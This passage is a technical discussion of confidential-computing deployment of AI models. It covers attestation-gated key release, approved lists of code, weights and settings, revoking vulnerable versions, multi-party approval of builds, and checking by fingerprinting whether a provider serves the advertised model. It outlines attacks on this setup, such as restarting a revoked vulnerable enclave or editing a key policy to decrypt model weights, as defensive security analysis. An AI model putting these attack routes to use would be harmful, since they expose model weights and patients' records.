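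For example, settings file 5 turns on the prompt cache. The lab approved this file for code version 3, which keeps a separate cache for each customer. Versions 1 and 2 share one cache among all customers, and the lab approved them for settings files that leave the cache off. With separate lists, the cloud company can start version 1 with file 5. One customer could then guess at another's prompts from the response times, even though every part of the service is on a list.

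The number of services grows quickly. A fourth code version would add 20 more services. If the lab then approved ten adapters and allowed at most one per request, the 80 services would become 880.

The hospital's settings file already prevents some of this because it contains the root hash of the weights, so each file works with only one set of weights. Separate lists of code and settings then admit 15 services. Adding the code version to each file would reduce that to five, as long as the startup code in every version checks that entry against its own version number.

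The lab can deal with the rest in two ways. It can list the six tested combinations and have the broker refuse everything else, or it can keep the separate lists and add constraints. Suppose it adds these two:

- Settings file 5 works only with code version 3.
- The quantised weights and settings file 4 work only with each other.

These constraints reduce the 60 services to 33, of which the lab has tested only six. Unlike constraints, a list of approved combinations also excludes problems that nobody has thought of yet.

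A list takes more work to maintain than constraints. If the lab released a new image every week, as Meta does for WhatsApp, and tested six combinations each time, it would add 312 entries to the list a year. With constraints, it would add 52 code versions and write a new constraint only when it found a conflict.

A mixture of exact lists and minimum versions seems reasonable. The lab can list exact combinations of code, weights and settings, because these affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. It can usually accept any processor firmware above a minimum version, since a firmware update should not change how the serving code reads a settings file.

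Standard formats could help the lab record what it tested. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for reference values, can also record facts that don't appear in the evidence, such as a firmware module's certification. These facts can be conditional, so they apply only if the machine's actual state matches what the verifier has accepted. The lab could record its own test results the same way, attaching "passed the summary test" to one combination instead of to code version 3 in general.

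### When two programs have the same attestation

The broker can check a combination only if the evidence distinguishes it from others. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a case where ordinary evidence doesn't. The company runs c8s, its own variant of Kubernetes, and usually treats an entire node (a machine that runs many programs) as one TEE. The launch measurement includes the software that starts the programs but can't include the programs themselves, because nobody knows at boot which ones will run.

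Two programs on the same node therefore have the same attestation. If the broker relied on the launch measurement alone, any program on the node could obtain the key to any other program's weights. The broker also can't rely on Kubernetes to identify the program making the request, because the company assumes that the Kubernetes control plane, which assigns programs to machines, may give false information. Identifying the program is harder still because the containers that fetch keys start before the program that will use them.

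Confidential AI therefore gives each program its own identity and ties the key to that identity. In its design, a program that runs the approved image with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key. This is the vendor's account of its own product, but the problem would affect any service that attests a shared machine.

### One start of the hospital's service

NVIDIA's reference design runs each group of containers in its own confidential VM, so the evidence describes one service. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the process into 12 steps. For the hospital's service, they look like this:

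1. The lab builds and signs the image that contains the serving code.
2. The lab encrypts the weights and writes the release rule.
3. The supplier of the confidential computing software and the cloud company register reference values for the VM, its runtime policy, the image, the GPU and the environment.
4. The cloud company prepares its Kubernetes cluster, GPUs and firmware.
5. Kubernetes assigns the service to a suitable machine.
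6. Kata, a program that runs containers inside virtual machines, starts the service in a measured confidential VM.
7. A helper program in the VM requests the weights key from the broker.
8. Another helper gets a fresh challenge and collects evidence about the processor, GPU, VM, image, runtime policy and identity.
9. The broker has the evidence checked against the reference values, the manufacturers' certificates and the release rule.
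10. The broker sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
11. The serving code reads the weights in protected memory.
12. The service starts accepting requests.

The cloud company helps register the values that the broker will later use to check the cloud company's machines. The lab should therefore calculate the expected values itself and compare them with the registered values before the broker starts using those.

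Now suppose the cloud company wants to turn on prompt logging. The hash of the settings file is in the boot command line, and the runtime policy specifies which start command the service may use. The table shows how far each attempt gets:

| What the cloud company changes | Where the start fails |
|---|---|
| `log_prompts=0` to `log_prompts=1` in the settings file | Step 6, because measured startup code finds the wrong hash |
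| The settings file and its hash in the command line | Step 9, because the VM's measurement is unexpected |
| The start command, to add a logging option | Step 6, because the command violates the runtime policy |
| The start command and the runtime policy | Step 9, because the policy is unexpected |
| The settings file, while sending evidence from an earlier start | Step 9, because the evidence contains an old challenge |
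| A logging setting in a file that nothing measures | Nowhere |

The broker would also miss a setting that the service reads for the first time after step 10.

The failures in step 9 depend on an honest broker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator as a threat the design does not cover. The design also relies on the cloud company, as operator, for availability, so the company can always refuse to run the service.

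### The Weight Custody Manifest

In NVIDIA's flow, the lab's rule is in the broker's configuration. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a developer preview that the company promoted in September 2026, instead puts the release conditions in a signed file that accompanies the weights. OPAQUE designed it for labs whose customers want to run valuable models on their own infrastructure, including national clouds that keep the weights inside one country. Help Net Security points out that without such a mechanism, a lab has no technical way to enforce its contract once the weights leave its servers.

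Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the manifest for the Agentic AI Foundation. It contains:

- an identifier for one set of weights
- the accepted measurements of the serving image
- the evidence that the hardware has to provide
- signatures from the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service
- optionally, a link to an OpenSSF signature on the model

A lab with four sets of weights would write four manifests, each listing only the images approved for that set. This prevents the cloud company from running weights with code that wasn't approved for them. It also prevents the company from running weights with settings that weren't approved for them, but only if the measurement of the serving image covers the settings.

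Besides the challenge and the measurement, the broker checks the signatures and certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. If the manifest requires a GPU, the broker also needs evidence from the GPU.

The broker must also know in advance which manifest to use. Otherwise the cloud company could create its own builder and custodian keys, sign a manifest that approves a program for copying weights, and send it along with the request. Every signature on that manifest would be valid, but a broker that stores the identity of the genuine manifest would reject it. It would also reject an old manifest that the lab signed but has since replaced.

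Siddique ran the public example with an approved measurement and then with a different one. The broker released the key for the first and refused it for the second, giving the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The example runs the broker and the machine in one Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. It shows that the code compares measurements correctly, but it doesn't test hardware protection.

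The public test suite has 91 cases across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They test the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the behaviour of a machine that holds a key, and the records of models derived from other models. All 91 pass, but they use artificial certificates and do not check the GPU's cryptography. Siddique calls this a self-test, not independent certification.

OPAQUE reports runs on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, with the AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence, though they come from the company itself. OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, but this doesn't make the protocol any safer. A lab would still have to test the exchange on the machines it plans to use.

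The manifest doesn't help against an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from a chip. OPAQUE refers to research on such attacks but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The manifest also doesn't make a bad program safe, because serving code that can export the weights can still do so after attestation.

### Old versions that can still obtain keys

Suppose the hospital's service runs version 41 of the serving code. The lab discovers that a malformed patient record can make this version run an attacker's instructions inside the TEE. The lab writes and approves version 42, and the cloud company moves all its machines to it, but nobody removes version 41 from the approved list.

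A thief who has broken into the cloud company's systems finds a copy of the old image and starts it on a spare machine. The broker releases the key because the hardware is genuine, the evidence is fresh, and version 41 is on the list with an expiry date months away. The thief then sends the malformed record and copies the weights out of the TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They warn that a lab must revoke a retired version's access to keys, taking particular care if it retired the version because of a security flaw. Installing the fix everywhere does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can still start the old version. Publishing the fix may make things worse if the lab leaves the old version on its approved list, since anyone can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

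Removing a version is harder when the list contains combinations. If version 41 appears in six entries and the lab deletes five, the thief can still use the sixth. The lab can avoid this by approving whole combinations but withdrawing single parts, so that a rule forbidding version 41 overrides every entry that contains it. The lab needs a record of which code version corresponds to each measurement, because the broker can't determine the version from a hash.

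The broker also needs the current list. If a custodian at another company runs the broker, someone could block the lab's update or restore last month's copy. The IETF draft includes lists that state which sources of reference values are currently active, so a verifier can check for more than new approvals. The broker could number these lists and refuse any older than the latest it has seen.

The hospital has to withdraw version 41 from its own list separately, or its client will keep sending records to any old machine that is still running. The client checks the attestation whenever it sets up a connection, so a change to the list takes effect at the next connection. Withdrawing the version can't bring back records already sent.

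### Machines that already have the key

Removing version 41 from the list stops new machines from getting the key, but it doesn't affect machines that already have it. The broker cannot delete the key from their memory.

Suppose the lab learns of the flaw at 9:00 on a Monday, and version 42 will not be ready until 15:00. Twenty machines are running version 41. The lab can choose from four measures, some of which it must set up in advance.

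#### Short-lived approvals

If each approval lasts seven days and the lab last renewed version 41 on Sunday evening, expiry alone would leave the approval valid for most of the week, so the lab should delete the entry at once. Expiry protects against a broker that never receives the deletion, and against entries everyone has forgotten.

If approvals lasted 24 hours, such a broker would stop accepting version 41 by Monday evening. But the lab would have to renew every entry every day. If the renewal system failed over a weekend, a good machine that crashed on Sunday could not get its key back.

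#### Re-attestation

The lab can require running machines to send new evidence every hour. The broker compares it with the current list, and a machine that fails the check has to stop serving and erase its key. With version 41 off the list, all 20 machines would stop by 10:00 if they behaved as designed.

The list has changed, but the evidence will usually look the same as it did at boot, even if an attacker has since taken over the machine. The instruction to erase the key is also part of version 41, so an attacker who controls that code can skip it. Re-attestation therefore works well on machines that nobody has attacked yet.

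The Weight Custody Manifest has a similar mechanism. A machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique notes that developers have to connect this mechanism to the serving program and to a suitable clock. He also warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory. The program may mark the key as deleted while a copy remains elsewhere.

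Hourly checks make the hospital dependent on the broker, much as the lab's 24-hour usage permissions do. If the broker is down for more than an hour, every machine stops. The separate service that renews those permissions could also run these checks, so the key service wouldn't have to stay online for them.

#### Restarts

A restart replaces the running software, and the machine must satisfy the current rule before it gets the key again. The lab can't force a restart, because the cloud company controls the machines. But the broker logs which machines received the key while running version 41, so the lab can ask the company to restart all of them.

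Copying the weights to the GPU takes about 14 seconds, but the machine also has to boot, read 140 GB from disk and compile its GPU kernels. Suppose a restart takes ten minutes in all. The cloud company could restart five machines at a time and finish in 40 minutes, with the service running at three-quarters capacity. It can do this only after 15:00, when there is an approved version to start. If the machines stop at 10:00, the hospital has no service for five hours. At 2,000 records a day, spread evenly, about 400 letters would have to wait or be written by hand.

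#### Key rotation

The lab can also encrypt the weights with a new key and stop using the old one. At 1 GB per second, uploading the new copy to the cloud company takes a little over two minutes. The hash of the original weights stays the same, so the lab doesn't have to approve them again.

If a thief has both the old key and the old encrypted files, rotating the key doesn't stop the thief from decrypting the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that attackers may steal encrypted weights and keep them until they find a way to decrypt them. Asking the cloud company to delete its old files protects only against someone who hasn't copied them yet. Rotation does protect the next version of the model, and using separate keys for different copies limits what a thief can decrypt with one stolen key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend not using one key for too many copies, partly because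 some encryption methods become unsafe when too much data is encrypted with the same key.

With envelope encryption, the lab can change the outer key quickly because the key service only has to re-encrypt one small inner key. The outer key never leaves the service, but the machines running version 41 received the inner key, which decrypts the weights. If the inner key has leaked, changing the outer key doesn't help, and the lab has to encrypt all 140 GB again with a new inner key.

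| Measure | What it stops | What it can't stop | Cost during the urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived approvals | New starts, even if the broker missed the deletion | Anything before the expiry date | None extra, but frequent renewals all year |
| Re-attestation | Running machines that still follow their instructions | A machine under an attacker's control | No service until version 42 is ready |
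| Restarts | Old software still in memory | Use of a key that has already leaked | Reduced capacity for 40 minutes |
| Key rotation | Use of a leaked key on newly encrypted weights | Decryption of old files with the old key | A new upload to every cloud, and new keys for all machines |

The lab should delete version 41 from the list on Monday morning, because that barely affects the hospital while the 20 machines keep running. A machine that crashes before 15:00 will stay down, but the thief can no longer start a new one. Whether to stop the running machines too is a harder choice, and depends on how easily someone could send them a malformed record. If only the hospital's client can send requests, the lab might leave them running for the six hours and watch for unusual failures. If the service has many customers, any of them could be the attacker, so the lab has more reason to stop the machines.

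The withdrawal also takes away the cloud company's usual remedy for a bad update. If version 42 crashes on long records, engineers would normally go back to version 41, but the broker will no longer give it a key. Version 40 may have the same flaw as version 41. The lab could prepare by keeping a second approved settings file that turns off the affected feature, and by testing it with the current code before an emergency.

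## Who sets the approved list when the parties disagree

The lab could withdraw version 41 without asking anyone, because it owns the weights key. Putting a new build (one fixed combination of code, weights and settings) into service takes all three parties, because it needs the lab's key, the cloud company's machines and the hospital's records. Each party judges a build by what that party could lose, so they may reach different conclusions about the same build.

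### What each party looks for

The lab wants the weights to stay inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a model owner must be able to trace how the weights move through the program and confirm that nothing copies or logs them outside it. The lab also wants its safety classifier in place, because it has few other ways to notice misuse on another company's machines. It may want to keep some of the serving code secret too, since the code can reveal the model's architecture.

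The cloud company has to keep the service running. It wants to install security fixes as soon as they are ready, and it needs enough diagnostic information to repair a failed machine.

The hospital wants nobody to keep the records it sends once the model has answered. It also wants to inspect the code that handles them, or pay someone to do so, because it owes its patients confidentiality no matter who runs the machines.

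These aims conflict. The hospital can't inspect secret code, the classifier may produce reports about patients' records, and reviewing every build delays the cloud company's fixes.

### Which builds can run

Suppose the parties have four builds to choose from:

| Build | Features | Lab | Cloud company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifier, some secret code, no diagnostic records | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
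| 2 | Classifier, published code, limited diagnostic records | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 | Like build 2, but with faster, secret GPU code | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| 4 | Published code, no classifier, no diagnostic records | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

If L, C and H are the sets of builds that the lab, the cloud company and the hospital accept, the service can use only builds in all three:

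L ∩ C ∩ H = {1, 2, 3} ∩ {2, 3} ∩ {2, 4} = {2}

The parties can enforce this without a committee, because the cloud company doesn't start build 1, the lab's key broker doesn't give build 4 a key, and the hospital's client doesn't send records to build 3.

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in build 2, and all three parties withdraw it. The sets become {1, 3}, {3} and {4}, which have no build in common. Every party still has a build it would accept, but the hospital has no service. The same would happen if only one party withdrew build 2.

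Build 3 is the closest alternative, because only the hospital objects to it. The lab could show the secret code to an auditor the hospital trusts, or the parties could wait for a repaired build 2. They could also have agreed on a spare build in advance, but if it shared the flawed code, they would have to remove it from the list at the same time.

Agreement gets harder as more customers share the service. Suppose ten hospitals each accept 80 per cent of the builds that the lab and cloud company accept. If they decided independently, all ten would accept only about 11 per cent of those builds. Real hospitals would probably agree more often, especially if they used the same auditor. The lab could instead run different builds for different customers, but it would need more machines and tests.

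### Arrangements for approving builds

#### One company approves everything

Apple's Private Cloud Compute avoids disagreement by leaving the decision to Apple. Even when the service runs in Google's data centres, Apple keeps complete control over its software, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

Apple limits its dependence on other companies. It keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, it bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor could not make false software look genuine on its own. Apple could still approve harmful software itself, although its public log would make that easier to discover.

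This arrangement allows quick decisions, and it suits a company that supplies both the devices and the service. The hospital would have to accept whatever that company approved or stop using the service.

#### The model provider sets the measurements

In the Kubernetes version of its reference architecture, NVIDIA assigns these roles:

| Party | What it controls | What the others don't trust it with |
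|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving code, approved measurements, rule for the model key | The customer's infrastructure, data stores and platform logs |
| Data owner | Permitted users, data that may enter, retention | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Machines, firmware, network, monitoring | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Container runtime, virtual machine image, attestation and measurement tools | Unencrypted weights and customer data, unless a contract allows it |
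| Key-release authority | Reference values, configuration of the key service | Administration of the machines, by default |

NVIDIA also lists the application's developer, who implements the data owner's rules, and the end user.

The hospital can decide what data enters the service and how long anyone may keep it, but the lab decides which software receives the data. NVIDIA acknowledges that the architecture doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider. If the machines are on the hospital's network, the hospital can block most outgoing connections. The program still has to reach the lab's key service, and a malicious image could send records over that encrypted connection. An attestation and a key are small, so the hospital could limit how much data passes through the connection.

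The lab defines the approved measurements, but the key-release authority holds the reference values that the broker uses. A dishonest authority could therefore add a program that the lab never approved. The lab can avoid this by running the key service itself.

In NVIDIA's version for ordinary confidential VMs, the model provider controls the whole virtual machine image. In the Kubernetes version, the software supplier controls that image and the model provider controls only the workload inside it. The model provider then has to trust the supplier's image as well as its own workload.

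#### Each party checks for itself

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes a private adapter service in which the client and the adapter's owner each apply their own policy before releasing their secrets. Neither has to see the other's checks. The service can answer only after the owner has sent the key and the client has sent a request, so it must satisfy both policies. Neither party can expose the other's secret by loosening its own policy.

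One party can still stop the service for both by setting a strict policy. In the experiment, the platform passed only because the researchers' policy accepted out-of-date components. If the hospital had required up-to-date components, it would have had to wait for the cloud company to install them.

Microsoft is previewing something similar for joint data analysis. Slides by Russinovich (2026) show two companies using Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, each uploading its own key with its own release policy.

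Separate checks also require that each party can judge software. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce TEE software, notes that auditing source code and compiling it to get a trusted measurement takes more time and expertise than most users have. A few skilled people can do this and publish the measurements for everyone else. But if the hospital copies its reference values from them, they effectively control its list.

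#### Several parties have to agree

The parties can also keep one shared list and vote on changes. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework is software for running an application jointly inside TEEs. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) explains that the framework's members vote on proposals, including those to add a new code version to the trusted set. By default, a proposal needs more than half the votes.

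Under majority voting, a build needs the votes of two of the three parties. Before anyone withdraws build 2, this rule admits builds 2 and 3, because the lab and the cloud company both accept build 3. After the withdrawal, the rule still admits build 3, so the service could continue. But the service would process the hospital's records with code the hospital had rejected, unless the hospital's client also had its own list.

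The framework's rules, called a constitution, can give some members a veto. The constitution can also allow members to vote to change it. A hospital with a veto over new code should therefore make sure it also has a veto over changes to the voting rules. Otherwise the lab and the cloud company could vote to remove the hospital's veto over code and then approve build 3.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that releases secrets to attested applications. Its policies can specify the accepted measurements, machines, command-line options and environment variables. Anyone who wants to change a policy needs a certificate and the approval of a policy board, which can prevent any one party from obtaining the secrets. *TeeDAO* (2026) proposes recorded group decisions for the related problem of deciding which TEEs to admit to a group or expel from it.

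*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of joint approval that ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret test questions from MLCommons, an industry group. Google didn't want to hand over the weights, and the evaluators didn't want Google to see the questions. Both sides uploaded their material to a TEE, which ran code only after both had approved it. The party that set up the TEE had no extra power except to switch it off.

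The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, and Google also owned the model, so the evaluators had no independent operator between their questions and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues say that the protection assumes the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer don't collude.

The parties can also agree on a list once and forbid all later changes. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) describes a system that seals a list of the participants, programs, permitted data flows and outputs into the virtual machine's attested state. Thijsman and colleagues criticise Azure's clean rooms because the participants or administrators can vote to change the specification after attestation. That is a fair objection for a hospital that sends records over several months. But under sealed rules, the parties would have to start a new machine and agree on a new list for every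 change.

#### An auditor approves code that others can't see

If the lab won't publish its code, an outside auditor could read it under a confidentiality agreement and sign the measurement of the build. The hospital would then rely on the auditor's honesty and skill.

*Attestable Audit* replaces part of that trust with automated checks in TEEs:

1. The lab gives its secret source code to a builder program in a TEE. The builder compiles the code and produces an attestation that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
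2. The lab gives the same source to an auditing program in a TEE, which runs the agreed checks. Its attestation links the hash of the source to the results.
3. The hospital confirms that both attestations contain the same source hash and the same build settings. It also confirms that the measurement from the builder matches the one from the running service.

The hospital then knows that the running program came from source code that passed the checks, although it has seen neither the source nor the program. But it needs to be able to inspect the builder and the auditing program, because a rigged version of either could approve anything.

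The lab could run many audits and show the hospital only the favourable ones, so the hospital should specify in advance which checks it requires. An audit's value also depends on the quality of its checks. The prototype ran Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code. Passing Bandit's checks is useful evidence, but it wouldn't rule out a carefully hidden way to copy prompts.

#### Who can defeat each arrangement

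The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the hardware works and the approved code has no accidental flaws:

| Arrangement | Who can defeat it alone | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One company approves everything | That company | The company decides |
| Model provider sets the measurements | The model provider can expose the records, and the key-release authority can expose the weights | The model provider decides |
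| Each party checks separately | Nobody, if each party controls its own list and can judge the code | The service stops |
| Majority vote | Nobody, but two of three parties can | The majority decides |
| Unanimous vote | Nobody, if the rules can't change without unanimity | The list stays as it was |
| Outside auditor | The auditor | The auditor decides |

The cloud company can stop the service under any of these arrangements by switching off its machines. Separate checks seem best for the example, because the lab and the hospital each have a secret to protect and neither has to accept the other's judgement. The hospital can still hire an auditor to help decide what belongs on its own list.

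### Why editing the list amounts to decrypting the weights

All these arrangements depend on who can change the rule for releasing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what could happen if a lab keeps its key in Amazon's key service and an attacker takes over the lab's administrator account:

1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the lab's cloud storage.
2. The attacker finds out which key encrypts them.
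3. The attacker edits that key's policy to allow decryption from the attacker's own account.
4. The key service decrypts the weights for the attacker.

The new policy no longer requires attestation, so the attacker doesn't need to break into a TEE or forge an attestation. Even if the key service did require it, the attacker could approve a program that copies the weights by adding its measurement to the list. The hardware would then correctly report that an approved program was running.

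Anyone allowed to edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights, even without permission to use the decryption key directly. The same is true of anyone who can appoint a new editor or reset an editor's password. If the lab approves builds by signature, whoever controls the signing key can also decrypt the weights.

Where the lab puts the key service determines who these people are. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

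| Place | Who could change the rule | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, in the lab's account | The lab's account administrators and the cloud company | Convenient, but the cloud company can reach the key |
| The lab's own key service, on the lab's machine | The lab's own administrators | The lab has to protect the keys, secure an outside connection and check attestations correctly |
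| A key service inside the TEE | Whoever can approve a new version or change its rules | Storing keys safely and generating them from secret random numbers |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the lab's own service eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. This is true of an attacker who has only the cloud account, but one who takes over the lab's machine could still change the policy. Moving the service helps the lab mainly because the lab no longer has to trust the cloud company.

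If the key service runs in the TEE, the key never has to leave protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the service may have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory. If every copy of the service stopped, the lab would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new key.

The lab can also require two people to approve each edit. Suppose it has four administrators, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over any given administrator's account in a year. An attacker who needs only one account to edit the list has a 3.9 per cent chance of success, which falls to about 0.06 per cent if two are needed. This assumes that the takeovers are independent, but a single weakness in the lab's login system could expose all four accounts.

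Removing an entry is less dangerous than adding one, because a removal can stop the service but can't release a key to a new program. The lab could let one administrator remove a build immediately, but require two people and a day's delay to add one.

The hospital has the same problem with its client. If the lab supplies the client software and updates its reference values automatically, the lab can add a build the hospital has never seen. The hospital has to control those updates itself if it wants its list to be independent.

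### Secret serving code and inspection

NVIDIA argues that parties don't usually need to read all of each other's code. They can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy. But it adds that code handling regulated data, such as a hospital's patient records, may still need a source review or an outside audit.

A system can limit what the lab's code does without revealing the code. *Tyche* (2025) describes a system for users, model owners and cloud providers who don't trust one another. It puts the program that runs the model in a sealed compartment inside a confidential VM. The rest of the VM can't read the compartment's memory, so the model owner can safely send the weights there. The compartment has no direct connection to the cloud provider's host and communicates through the surrounding code. The hospital could inspect that surrounding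 code without seeing the lab's program.

This compromise protects confidentiality better than it protects the quality of the answers. The hospital can't tell whether the secret program uses a calculation that needs less computing power but makes more mistakes. If the program serves several customers, it might also hide one customer's text in another's answers. The surrounding code could prevent this by giving each customer a separate compartment, but that would take more memory.

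Trask and colleagues suggest showing the other party most of the code and hiding only selected parts. Software in the TEE checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, which includes operations such as adding two tables of numbers but nothing that uses the network. The lab can then hide how it combines ordinary calculations, but the hidden code can't send anything out. The hospital has to trust the list, because one function with an unexpected way to write a file could undo the protection. The visible code and the permitted functions may also reveal part of the lab's architecture.

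### Abuse monitoring and no retention

The lab wants to detect misuse spread over several requests, but the hospital wants nobody to keep those requests. Anthropic first chose the 30-day retention rule that Axios reported. It later announced a programme that would let such customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

The hospital needs to ask what a company means by "no retention." According to OpenAI's documentation, its zero data retention option keeps customers' content out of the logs OpenAI uses to monitor abuse. But even with the option on, some functions may store data that an application needs.

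OpenAI's Private Safety Processing leaves the text under the customer's control and sends OpenAI a limited signal. OpenAI can use this signal when deciding whether to act against a customer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026).

Both sides give something up. The hospital must keep its prompts after each request and protect them. OpenAI can't read the evidence behind an alert unless the customer cooperates, which is a problem if the customer is misusing the model.

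CORDE, the disclosure log by Shiina and colleagues, offers another compromise because it also records what the provider receives for safety monitoring or repairs. In the café example, the user finds the leak in the log and gives the provider a summary of the incident that omits the secret. The provider passes the summary to a second AI agent inside the TEE. This agent reads the saved conversation and identifies the malicious web page as the cause. CORDE records the agent's report, which also omits the secret, before the provider receives it.

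Shiina and colleagues found that recording disclosures made tasks on a standard test of AI agents take only 0.44 per cent longer. The main drawback is that users may learn of a disclosure only after it has happened. If the service sends a patient's record to the wrong person at 10:00, the hospital can't undo that by reading the log at 17:00. The design also assumes that a provider will avoid misconduct that users could detect. This assumption is more plausible for a company with a reputation to protect than for an employee who plans to leave.

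For the hospital's service, the parties could combine the daily count of flagged requests with diagnostic logs that only the hospital can open.

### Urgent patches and prior review

Suppose the cloud company has a repaired version of build 2 ready at 15:00 on Monday, but the hospital's auditor needs ten days for a full review. If the hospital waits for the review, staff have to write about 20,000 letters by hand. If it uses the new version immediately, it sends the records for those letters to code that nobody on its side has examined.

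The auditor could review only the changes. If the patch changes 40 lines and the build is reproducible, the auditor can read those lines, compile the program and compare the measurement on Monday afternoon. This is much faster than reviewing everything, but a short change can have a large effect, as with the 4-byte hash check that WhatsApp's auditors described.

The hospital could also give the new build a provisional approval that expires after ten days unless the full review succeeds. This would keep the service running, but if an auditor found a hidden leak on the tenth day, nobody could recover the records that had already leaked. The hospital could reduce that risk by using the provisional build only for urgent letters.

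A third option is for the hospital to approve certain changes in advance. If the machine measures the kernel and the serving code separately, the hospital could accept any kernel update signed by both the lab and the cloud company, as long as the serving code stays the same. The cloud company could then repair a kernel flaw within hours. But the kernel can read everything in an ordinary confidential VM, so the hospital would be trusting the two signers with all its records. The arrangement would fail if the signers colluded or an attacker stole both signing keys.

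Automated audits could make all of these safer, because the lab could run the same checks on every patch before anyone signs it. The checks would catch known kinds of mistakes quickly and leave the auditor more time for changes that affect prompts, logs and network connections.

If the patch only closes the flaw, the hospital could reasonably start by reviewing the changed lines in the repaired build 2 and approving the build provisionally. Any new diagnostic tool the cloud company also wants to add should wait for the full review, because the service can run without it.

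## Whether users can check what is running

The hospital approves the repaired build 2 on Monday afternoon. On Tuesday a doctor submits a patient record and receives a fluent discharge letter. A smaller model might have written an equally fluent letter, and a build that secretly copies every record would have returned the same one. To find out what is running, the hospital can study the answers, which requires no outside help, or check the attestation.

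### What the answers can reveal

Providers have a financial reason to substitute a smaller model for the one customers pay for, because it costs less to run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for substitutes among "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three services, comparing the answers to diagnostic questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 resembled a different model from the one advertised. For example, one service sold GPT-4o-mini, but its answers were closest to those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

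The researchers also tested this fingerprinting method on six services they had set up themselves, half of which ran the advertised model. It was right 96 per cent of the time, raising false alarms in 3 per cent of cases where the model was as advertised and missing 5 per cent of substitutions. Most of the eleven mismatches are therefore probably real, though Zhang and colleagues stress that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it.

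Another of their results should worry a hospital more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. Fingerprinting still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash all three times. The tests can't show why accuracy fell, but a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop.

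Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a very cheap test. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, language models favour some answers, and their favourites differ. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor puts five such questions to a trusted service, such as the developer's own, 1,000 times each and counts the answers.
2. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service 50 times each.
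3. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference if the two services behave alike.
4. The auditor combines the five p-values into one and raises an alarm if the result is 0.05 or less.

Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the suspect service picks it in 15 of 50. If both behaved alike, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 30,000 audits.

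Some questions may fail to separate two models, so the researchers combine the p-values in a way that preserves one strong result among several weak ones:

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan(π(1/2 − pⱼ))

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

J is the number of questions. If one of five questions gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, which is still low enough to raise an alarm.

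Miao and colleagues tested 16 models by having each one pose as each of the others, which makes 240 pairs. Even the hardest pair had an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models they studied in more detail, over 99.5 per cent of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, applied a similar idea to one-word answers from 165 models and found more errors. When the test was set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, the rate of each was 7.3 per cent. At that rate, a hospital that tested an honest service once a day would get about 27 false alarms a year.

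#### Quantised copies and other difficulties

To use either test, the hospital would need a trusted service running the lab's secret model, and only the lab could provide one. The 240 pairs also didn't include a model and its own quantised copy, which might be the swap a cloud company would be most tempted to make.

Quantised copies are hard to detect from their answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right 49 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. On a general knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and a quantised copy 77.8. The hospital might therefore lose little on average, but these scores don't show whether rare mistakes, such as a misread dose, become more common.

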